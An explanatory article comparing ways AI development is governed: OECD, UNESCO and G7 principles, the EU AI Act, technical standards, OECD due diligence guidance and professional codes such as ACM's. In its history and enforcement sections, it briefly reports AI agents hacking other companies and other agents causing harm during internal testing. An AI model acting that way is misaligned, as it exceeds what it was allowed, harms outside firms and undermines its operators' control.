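# Standards for ethical and legal AI development: professional codes, technical standards and international frameworks compared

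## What kinds of rules govern AI, and what does it mean to be bound by one?

Standards for ethical and legal AI development are written rules about how companies and individuals should design, test, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). They range from one-page statements of broad values to laws hundreds of pages long. They have multiplied as AI has come to be used in decisions about people's jobs, loans and benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's law of the same name, explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant, for example, may struggle to establish whether the rejection was unfair.

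The rules fall into six kinds. Ethics principles are short statements of values, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Professional codes set rules of conduct for the members of a practitioners' association, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals. Technical standards are requirements or guidance from a standards body. The one AI companies cite most is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI work. Company commitments are public promises that no law required, such as the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It describes how the company tests its most capable models and what it does if they prove dangerous. Statutes are laws passed by a legislature, such as the EU AI Act. Treaties are agreements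 between states, such as the Framework Convention on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

| Kind and example | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles: OECD AI Principles | Governments, companies or civil society groups | Governments and anyone who builds or uses AI | Usually nobody, for a single company | Criticism |
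| Professional code: ACM Code of Ethics | An association of practitioners | Its individual members | The association, after a complaint | At worst, loss of membership |
| Technical standard: ISO/IEC 42001 | Expert committees of a standards body | Any organisation that adopts it | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate | Loss or refusal of the certificate |
| Company commitment: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company itself | Mostly the company, sometimes outside reviewers | Bad publicity, sometimes a lawsuit |
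| Statute: EU AI Act | A legislature | The companies and public bodies that the law names | Regulators and courts | Orders, fines, removal from the market |
| Treaty: Framework Convention on AI | Governments, by negotiation | States that ratify it | The member states, meeting together | Diplomatic pressure |

The third column matters because a professional code applies to an engineer but not the engineer's employer, and a treaty applies to a company only through the national law that a state passes to carry it out. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec differ from all six kinds because they address the AI model itself and describe how it should behave.

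Statutes also divide companies by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists the definitions of provider and deployer together. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is therefore a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to sort applicants is a deployer.

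Providers and deployers have different duties. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, illustrates this with the Act's transparency rules. The provider of a chatbot has to build in a notice that the user is talking to a machine. A shop that uses AI cameras to read its customers' facial expressions and target advertising accordingly is a deployer, and it has to put up a sign. Both companies may rely on a third, the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can do many kinds of task and, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains, forms the basis for a range of other companies' systems.

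### Soft law and hard law

Soft law consists of written norms that no court enforces directly. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties in force that create legal duties. Principles, guidelines, professional codes, technical standards and company commitments therefore start out as soft law.

Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. It adds that others, such as insurance companies, can enforce them indirectly. Neither who writes a rule nor how detailed it is determines whether it is soft law. Alongside the AI Act, the European Commission launched the AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations voluntarily. The OECD has published due diligence guidance for AI companies with six steps, from writing responsible conduct into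 company policy to remedying harm, but the underlying principles remain voluntary.

Soft law is popular for practical reasons. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* notes that any organisation can create or adopt a soft-law programme, adapt it as conditions change and apply it across borders, but calls lack of enforcement the main weakness. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, says that soft law relies on aligned incentives, so an organisation has to see enforcement as being in its own interest. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that about 70% of the 634 AI soft-law programmes in a database compiled by Arizona State University researchers do not publicly disclose any enforcement mechanism. Some of those programmes may have private mechanisms, but penalties are unlikely to deter violations if nobody knows about them.

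Written rules for computing are much older than the current interest in AI. The ACM adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and a fuller code in 1972. Many sets of AI principles appeared from about 2016, in what the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, speaking to Tech Monitor, called a first phase of abstract, high-level guidelines. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act and the Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a statute on developers of the most capable models, which *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of many recent state AI laws. Enforcement began in 2026. On 24 August the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways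 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had hacked other firms. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over one of those attacks, though the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

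### "Shall" and "should"

In a technical standard, the verb shows how strict each sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" gives permission. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, reserve "should" in their drafting rules for an option that is particularly suitable among several, or for a course of action that is "preferred but not necessarily required" (ISO/IEC, 2004). *9. Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, from the style manual of IEEE, a large engineering association, rules out "must" for requirements and reserves it for unavoidable situations.

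Suppose a standard contains the sentence "The organisation shall keep a record of every failed test." A company without such records does not conform, and an auditor who notices this should not certify the company until it has fixed the problem. If the sentence used "should" instead of "shall", the company could skip the records and still conform. Drafters can easily choose the wrong word, and KAN (2015), a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warned that careless drafting leaves users of a standard uncertain about what it requires.

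The IEEE manual defines "shall" as marking what someone has to do "in order to conform to the standard", but conforming is voluntary. In a statute, "shall" applies to everyone within the statute's scope, including companies that never agreed to it.

### Five ways in which a rule can bind

A rule can bind a company through law, contract, professional discipline, market access or reputation, or through more than one of these at once.

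Law is the most familiar kind of rule. Under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company must answer a formal request for information from the Commission. If it does not, the Commission can issue a further request and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine the company for non-compliance. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It is still unclear how far these powers extend. Several AI agents caused harm during internal testing, and *Europe Says Its AI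 Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how much the Act lets regulators do about such cases.

A contract binds only those who sign it, but it can turn almost any text into a duty. If a hospital buys diagnostic software under a contract that requires the supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001, and the supplier stops following it, the hospital can claim damages for breach or end the agreement. The contract could even make the standard's recommendations, which use the word "should", mandatory. But a patient harmed by the software usually cannot sue under a contract between two other parties.

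Market access can bind a company to a standard before any contract exists. A public buyer may consider only bidders with a certain certificate, or an insurer may refuse cover without one. A company that ignores the standard has broken no promise and faces no lawsuit, but it loses the sale. Legislators can restrict access in the same way by forbidding the sale of a product until its provider has shown that it meets set requirements.

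Professional discipline applies to individuals. It is powerful in medicine because a doctor who loses their licence must stop practising. Software development generally requires no licence, so a programmer expelled from the ACM can keep doing the same job.

Reputation is often the only enforcement behind ethics principles and company commitments. If somebody notices a broken promise, customers may leave, staff may resign and journalists may write about it. Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, for instance because they make products work together or bring reputational benefits. Guidelines that cut into profits are harder to make work, and Marchant gives the example of asking companies not to deploy ways of manipulating people.

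### A practical test

Because the rules differ in these ways, comparing them requires a measure that applies to both pledges and statutes. A rule binds in practice if it changes the behavior of a company that would prefer to break it.

Both halves of the test are needed. Many companies comply with rules that place no burden on them, and following a compatibility standard is weak evidence of being bound if the firm already wanted its products to work with others. Compliance is more informative when it was burdensome or when a competitor gained by doing the opposite. The words "because of it" exclude compliance that has another explanation, such as a separate law or a large customer requiring the same thing. Nobody can directly observe what a company would have done without the rule, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar developers with and without a code, or one company before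 and after its promise became inconvenient.

Hard law can fail this test. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but, as Gao explains, the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. One of those duties is to publish a summary of the data used to train a model, but Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none. Some of this may have been lawful, since the Act gives models already on the market more time. Still, some of the Commission's first formal requests went to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, which suggests that the legal duty alone had not made them act.

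A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it gains from a breach, *L* is what it could lose, and *p* is the probability of that loss. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act's 3% ceiling puts the largest fine at €300 million. If the company sees a one-in-ten chance of that fine, the expected cost is €30 million, so a breach worth €50 million is still profitable. With no enforcer, *p* is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters. A voluntary standard can give the company a stronger reason to comply than a statute does if a customer worth €100 million a year checks for the certificate and will certainly leave without it.

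The formula leaves out people who follow a rule because they think it is right or because their colleagues do. If a code leads an engineer to refuse to ship a product that would make the company money, the code passes the test without any penalty. Professional codes depend heavily on this kind of compliance.

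## What do the OECD and other AI principles say, and do they agree?

The OECD AI Principles are the first principles on AI that governments agreed among themselves. Ministers adopted them on 22 May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), after more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had worked on the text. The Recommendation has two halves. One consists of five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active part in building, deploying or operating AI:

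1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality or protecting the natural environment.
2. Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, understand roughly what it can and cannot do, and have enough information to challenge a result that harms them.
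4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.
5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

The other half is five recommendations to governments. Governments should invest in AI research, build up the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, help trustworthy systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries, including on technical standards. None of the five is to pass an AI law, and the closest is to review existing rules and adapt them "as appropriate".

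The principles leave developers a lot of room. All five use the word "should", and several add conditions. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. Under the third principle, it should explain in plain language which factors led to a refusal, but only "where feasible and useful". A bank with a very complex model could say that no such explanation is feasible. The bank should also give the applicant enough information to challenge the refusal, but the amount depends on what is "appropriate to the context", which in practice the bank decides.

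The OECD has revised the principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Broader changes in May 2024 added coverage of misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, set out in more detail what information developers should give, and introduced the passage on overriding or shutting down harmful systems. They also expanded the accountability principle, under which companies should now work with their suppliers and users to deal with risks.

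### What adherence commits a state to

An OECD Decision legally binds every member state that did not abstain when the OECD's Council adopted it, but a Recommendation is not legally binding. A state that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the other adherents expect it to do its best to implement the Recommendation. Companies in that state do not make this commitment themselves.

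By May 2024 the AI Principles had 47 adherents, according to the OECD (2024). These were the OECD's 38 member states, the EU and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). China does not adhere, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

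The main form of supervision is a periodic report. An OECD committee must report to the Council on how adherents are carrying out the Recommendation, first within five years of a revision and then at least every ten years. In the first such report, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the text. It counted about 850 separate policy initiatives and 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

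These figures are weak evidence that the Recommendation changed anything. Governments supplied the entries themselves in a survey. A programme to fund AI research counts as implementation as much as a rule on accountability, and many countries would have wanted an AI strategy anyway. The same report says few governments had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their strategies.

### UNESCO and the G7

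In November 2021, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer and more demanding text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All 193 member countries approved it, including China. The United States was not a member at the time, but it rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's ten principles overlap heavily with the OECD's and include fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. The main difference is that UNESCO also rules out using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). It also sets out tasks for governments in 11 policy areas, including gender, culture, education and health. To help countries carry these out, UNESCO offers a readiness assessment of their laws and institutions. Saudi Gazette reported that UNESCO published Saudi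 Arabia's completed assessment in December 2024.

The UNESCO text has no more legal force than the OECD's. Member states report on their progress, but UNESCO cannot penalise a state that ignores the text. China approved the passage on mass surveillance while operating one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the Hiroshima code of conduct addresses companies directly. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published it in October 2023 under Japan's presidency for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions are more concrete than the OECD's principles. For example, developers should test for risks before release, publish their systems' limitations, share information about incidents and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content so people can recognise it.

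Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company followed the code, so the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a set of standard questions based on the 11 actions. Companies answer them voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first version opened in February 2025. A simpler second version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which makes companies easier to compare.

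Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, nine of them from Japanese companies. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first to report, and Amazon followed in October. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published another 35 reports, including new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The second round also included the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, neither of which is an obvious developer of advanced AI. No Chinese company reported in either year, and Meta did not report in 2025.

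When the second version of the reporting framework opened, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. They could still keep their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

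A published report is also limited evidence of what a company does. The OECD does not review or verify the answers, and it warns that recognition does not certify that a company complies with the code. A company could therefore describe a careful testing process that it rarely uses, and the OECD would publish the description. The reports are still useful because outsiders can compare a company's answers with its later conduct.

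### How much the documents agree

Researchers have tried to measure agreement by collecting AI principles and counting the themes in them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed ethics guidelines from around the world and found 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Of the 11 principles they identified, none appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Only 14 documents mentioned sustainability, and six mentioned solidarity.

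*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents from different regions and kinds of organisation, and grouped their contents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, used a larger sample of 200 documents and identified 17 principles.

| | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
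|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 36 | 200 |
| Principles or themes | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 68% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 69% |

All three teams found the same themes to be among the most common, so the agreement does not depend on one sample. The exact percentages are less meaningful. Privacy appears in nearly all of Fjeld's documents but in little more than half of Jobin's, probably because Fjeld's team chose prominent documents, which tend to be longer and more comprehensive, and because each team defined its themes differently.

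The counts may also overstate how many people independently reached the same view. In Jobin and colleagues' sample, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, wrote three of the documents, while IBM, Intel and Microsoft wrote two each. Two more are successive versions of one IEEE text. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country produced any of its own. Corrêa and colleagues studied a much larger collection and still found that most documents came from North America and western Europe.

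Jobin and colleagues found that only three of the documents were aimed specifically at AI developers or designers. Another 27 addressed several groups at once, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own members or staff, and 13 did not identify an audience.

### One word, several demands

Documents that a survey counts as sharing a principle can still ask for different things. Jobin and colleagues grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency, but found that the documents disagreed about what developers should disclose. Different documents called for disclosure of the source code, how the developer used data, the system's limitations, who was responsible for it or how much money had gone into it. They also proposed different methods, with audits suggested mostly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly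 by the private sector.

If transparency means that the bank's customers should know when AI is involved, one line on the application form is enough. If it means that they should understand a refusal, the bank has to work out which factors mattered in each case, which may require a different model. If it means publishing the source code, the bank has to give up a trade secret, and most customers would learn nothing useful from the code. If it means an audit, an outside expert would learn how the system works, but customers might know no more than before. The bank could do only the easiest of these and still truthfully say that it supports transparency.

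Different meanings of fairness can be incompatible. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 people in the first group would repay it but only 20 in the second. A bank that could predict this perfectly would lend to exactly those 70 people. This would be fair in the sense that the bank made no mistakes about anyone, but it would accept 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Fairness can also mean accepting both groups at the same rate. The bank could do this by making 35 loans to each group, but it would then refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not. A principle that only requires fairness does not specify which meaning the bank should use.

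The broad wording is partly deliberate. Nearly 50 governments with different laws could accept the OECD's text because it left such choices open. A more precise definition of fairness would have given developers clearer guidance, but fewer governments would probably have accepted it.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for publishing ethical principles to look responsible and avoid regulation. The charge is often made against companies, which wrote 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, slightly more than government agencies did.

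The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 members of the expert group that wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019. In an article for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month, he complained that industry had dominated the group, which included only four ethicists. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but in the final guidelines these became "critical concerns".

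Defenders of AI principles reply that the principles supply the vocabulary for later law. The clearest example is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD reported in 2024 that both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had adopted its updated wording. This helps companies that sell in several countries, because they can apply much the same test everywhere to decide whether a product counts as AI. But a definition creates no duties on its own, and adopting one is a much smaller step than turning a principle into an enforceable rule.

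Metzinger's red lines are a better test. The AI Act, which the EU adopted five years after the guidelines, bans certain kinds of social scoring. So the voluntary guidelines did not stop the EU from legislating, contrary to what a simple version of the ethics-washing charge would predict. It is harder to show that they helped, since they had softened their position on social scoring and the law later took a firm one. The case suggests that principles can put a subject on the agenda but that legislators still have to make the difficult choices. In the meantime, companies could point to principles for several years without facing AI-specific penalties.

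Even a company that sincerely accepts the principles needs more detailed instructions. The need is greater if, as the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues, AI development lacks the professional institutions that put medicine's principles into practice. The OECD has tried to provide some of that detail.

### The OECD's due diligence guidance

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which explains how to apply the AI Principles and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. Governments adopted the Guidelines in 1976 and last revised them in 2023. They cover business conduct in general, including human rights, working conditions and the environment. Due diligence, a process that comes from the Guidelines, means continually finding, preventing and accounting for the harm that a company's activities may cause.

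The OECD's guidance covers more companies than most AI rules do. It divides them into three groups. The first supplies what AI developers need, such as labelled data, computing power, chips or investment. The second designs, develops, deploys and operates AI systems. The third uses AI in other kinds of business, such as banking or manufacturing. One company can belong to several groups, and small firms are included, although the OECD expects less of them. The guidance excludes mining and the manufacture of hardware components because the OECD has separate advice on them.

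The OECD and the AI Act use "deploy" differently. For the OECD, deploying a system means making it available to others. Deployers in the AI Act's sense belong in the OECD's third group, among the users of AI.

What a company should do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it through a business partner. For example, an AI developer causes harm if its own staff have to view violent images without support. It contributes to harm if it gives a contractor deadlines that the contractor can meet only through excessive overtime. It is linked to harm if it buys data from a supplier that mistreats its workers for reasons unrelated to the developer. A company should stop causing or contributing to harm and help to put it right. When it is only linked to the harm, it should use its influence over the partner.

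The first of the guidance's six steps is to build responsible conduct into the company's policies and management. The OECD suggests, for instance, that senior managers take charge of AI due diligence, that the company decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate, and that staff have a way to report problems. It also suggests changing incentives, for example by including responsible conduct in employees' evaluations.

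The second step is to identify harms that have happened or could happen. A developer might keep a register of all its AI systems, screen each new one with a short questionnaire and examine the risky ones in depth. The OECD also recommends looking outside the company, at court cases, incident databases and reports from affected communities. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe and most likely harms.

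Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the remaining steps. In the third, a company stops, prevents or reduces the harms it has found. It might release a system to a few users before a wide release, and prepare a way to pause it if serious harm is imminent. The OECD recognises that some AI markets have so few suppliers that a company cannot easily stop using a bad one. A company in that position should report the problem internally, keep monitoring it and reconsider the decision to stay when circumstances change.

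The fourth step is to check whether these measures work, and the fifth is to tell the public and the people affected about significant harms and the company's response. The sixth is to remedy any harm the company caused or contributed to, by trying to restore the victims to the position they would otherwise have been in. Freshfields lists five forms of remedy: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (for example, an apology) and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

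The guidance's main addition to the principles is on remedy. The five AI Principles call for giving people information they can use to challenge a result, but they do not set out what a company owes people its system has already harmed. The OECD considers that other AI frameworks cover remedy and the involvement of affected people less thoroughly.

Each step comes with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can use the tables to avoid doing the same work twice, but the OECD does not treat the provisions as equivalent. It also warns companies against relying on the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance, and following all six steps does not protect a company that has broken the law.

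### Complaints to National Contact Points

The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are voluntary for companies, but an OECD Decision legally obliges each government that adheres to them to set up a National Contact Point (NCP), which promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. According to the OECD, any individual or organisation can complain to the NCP in the country where the company is based or in one where it operates, wherever the harm happened. A Kenyan data labeller could therefore complain to the American NCP about an American developer, even though Kenya has no NCP.

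The complainant explains which parts of the Guidelines the company has allegedly failed to follow and gives evidence. The NCP first decides whether the issue deserves further examination. If it does, the NCP offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It has to publish a final statement whether or not they agree, and it can recommend what the company should do. Some NCPs also state whether they think the company followed the Guidelines.

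An NCP cannot force a company to take part, hand over documents, pay compensation or a fine, or withdraw a product. In 2013, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the British NCP that Bahrain had used surveillance software sold by Gamma International, a British company, against activists. In its 2015 final statement, the NCP criticised Gamma's approach to human rights. It could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, a question that a court with the power to demand sales records might have settled.

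A government can also impose its own consequences. Canada withdraws official help with foreign trade from companies that refuse to cooperate with its NCP, as it did with the mining company China Gold in 2015. But most of the pressure comes from publicity, which is likely to work better on a company that sells to well-known brands or public bodies than on one whose customers do not care. Some countries, including China, do not adhere to the Guidelines, so anyone with a complaint about a Chinese AI developer needs to find an adhering country where the developer operates.

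The new guidance gives complainants a more detailed account of what responsible AI companies should do, but OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that monitors the Guidelines, found it disappointing. OECD Watch mainly objected that the guidance does not list and illustrate the many ways AI can harm human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticised the OECD for not addressing governments that might misuse AI, especially repressive ones, and for only implying that other AI laws and standards are weak on remedy. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that trade unions had a similar complaint about the missing risks and wanted the text to recognise the role of collective bargaining.

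The OECD deliberately left out a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would stay useful as the technology changed, and it expects each company to identify its own priorities. That is reasonable for a company acting in good faith, but less helpful in a dispute, where a company can argue that it followed all six steps and gave priority to something else. A complainant could answer this argument more easily if the OECD had named the harm in question as one that developers of that kind of system should normally examine. OECD Watch hopes that the OECD's planned online examples for particular risks and types of company will fill some of this gap, and it already advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints about AI.

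## What do professional codes ask of developers, and do they change behaviour?

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct is the best-known professional code in computing. ACM's governing council adopted the current version on 22 June 2018, replacing one from 1992. Cherri Pancake recalled as ACM president that many members in 1992 saw their work as "purely technical". The code contains 25 principles, each with guidance on how to apply it (ACM, 2018). ACM requires its members to commit to these principles and encourages other computing professionals to follow them.

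Under the ACM Code, developers should think in advance about everyone a system might affect, and should undo or reduce any harm it causes by accident. They should also report any signs of danger they see. If managers do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, although ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Developers should keep an employer's secrets unless those secrets are evidence that someone has broken the law or the Code, and even then they should disclose them only to appropriate authorities.

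The fairness principle prohibits discrimination on grounds such as age, race and disability. A developer can breach it unintentionally, because failing to design a system for a wide range of people may count as discrimination. People should also have some way to challenge a decision, even if the process behind it was careful.

Under the principle on evaluating risks, developers should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. When principles conflict, the public good is "the paramount consideration", and managers have a heightened responsibility to keep it central.

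Suppose a developer is testing an AI system that decides which hospital patients a doctor should see first, and finds that it underestimates how ill older patients are. Under the Code, the developer should clearly report this and not help to release the system unchanged. The Code is less clear about how small the error must be for release to be acceptable, how long to wait for managers to act, or which outside authority to approach. ACM leaves these questions to the developer's judgement and describes the Code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

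### The IEEE, AAAI and newer codes

IEEE's code of ethics for its members is much shorter, with ten commitments, and is separate from its technical standards. Members agree to put public safety, health and welfare first, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger people or the environment. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The code refers to AI only as "intelligent systems", and commits members to helping people understand what such systems can do and how they affect society. An IEEE member who builds AI therefore has the same general duty to protect the public as one who builds power stations, but the code gives no specific instructions on testing a model.

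The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted a code in January 2019 that it had adapted from ACM's. Most of the changes replace "computing professional" with "AI professional". One of the few substantive differences concerns privacy. ACM members should use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas AAAI members should use it in accordance with applicable laws. AAAI's privacy requirement is therefore less demanding than ACM's in countries with weak privacy law.

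Professions that use AI have also started to mention it in their codes. In April 2026 the Institution of Civil Engineers, a British-based professional body, published a new code that covers AI and other disruptive technologies. According to ICE (2026), the code contains specific guidance on how members should maintain integrity and accountability when they use such tools. An engineer who relies on AI to check a bridge design remains answerable for the design. In the same month AAPOR (2026), the association of American opinion researchers, proposed changes to its code, partly because of AI, and put them to a vote of its members. It also planned to stop reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle. Both revisions address professionals who use AI in their own work, rather than the people who develop the models.

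### What happens after a complaint

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics judges complaints that members have broken the Code. Under procedures ACM published in 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, though the committee's chair could accept a later one. If the chair took up the case, ACM staff or committee members could interview the people involved and review documents. The chair then decided whether the member had broken the Code and recommended a penalty. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before ACM's Council, which could impose a penalty only if three-quarters of all its members voted for it. ACM has since set up a separate appeals committee, whose decisions are final.

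ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension and bans from its conferences and publications. It cannot fine anyone or award compensation to a victim.

ACM has about 100,000 members but handles very few cases under its Code. *Communications of the ACM*, the association's magazine, reported in early 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year and investigated two to five of them. ACM receives more claims of publishing misconduct, which it handles separately. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims in the 2025 financial year, 62 of them about authorship, including plagiarism.

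The one expulsion ACM has described in detail was also about academic conduct. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, the Council unanimously expelled a professor of computer engineering in June 2021 for corrupting the peer review of research papers. ACM found that the professor had passed reviewers' names and scores to a student, and had the student draft comments that reviewers then posted as their own. ACM also banned the professor from its journals and conference proceedings until 2036. This publishing ban is serious for an academic but would matter far less to a developer at a company.

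The procedures are poorly suited to harmful AI for other reasons too. The effects of a flawed system may take longer than 180 days to appear. ACM could also decline a complaint already under litigation or government investigation, as the most serious AI cases are likely to be. It keeps most proceedings confidential, so other developers rarely learn what the Code means in practice. In 2023 ACM consulted its members on a draft policy that would have let it tell an offender's employer about a serious violation. This could have given its penalties more weight in industry, but a law firm warned ACM of a significant risk of defamation claims.

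### Should AI developers need a licence?

Doctors and lawyers can lose much more than an ACM member can, because they need a licence to practise. Lawyers can no longer represent clients once a court or bar authority disbars them. Losing the licence usually ends a career in either profession. Losing membership of an association doesn't have the same effect. An American doctor can leave the American Medical Association, which publishes a detailed code of ethics, and continue to treat patients.

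Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, proposes licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Licensing could begin with systems built for public bodies or unusually dangerous uses, such as facial recognition for the police. Mittelstadt finds it odd that societies license the professions that serve the public but not the people who build machines to assist or replace them. As AI takes over part of a doctor's judgement, some of the risk that justified licensing doctors moves to developers who need no licence.

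A licence could also help developers stand up to their employers. If only licensed developers could approve a medical AI system, a manager whose first developer refused would have to find another licensed developer, who would risk the same penalty.

There are substantial practical objections to licensing AI developers. They come from many disciplines and often work in large international teams, so a regulator would struggle to decide who needs a licence. When a system goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace the fault to one person. Software engineering also has no well-defined equivalent of medicine's standard of care, an accepted account of what a competent doctor would do, so a disciplinary panel would have little to judge a developer against. Licensing would make it harder and more expensive to enter the field, which tends to benefit those already in it. It could also let companies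 blame individual developers. Mittelstadt warns that professional ethics can focus attention on unethical individuals when the real problem is an organisation or its business model.

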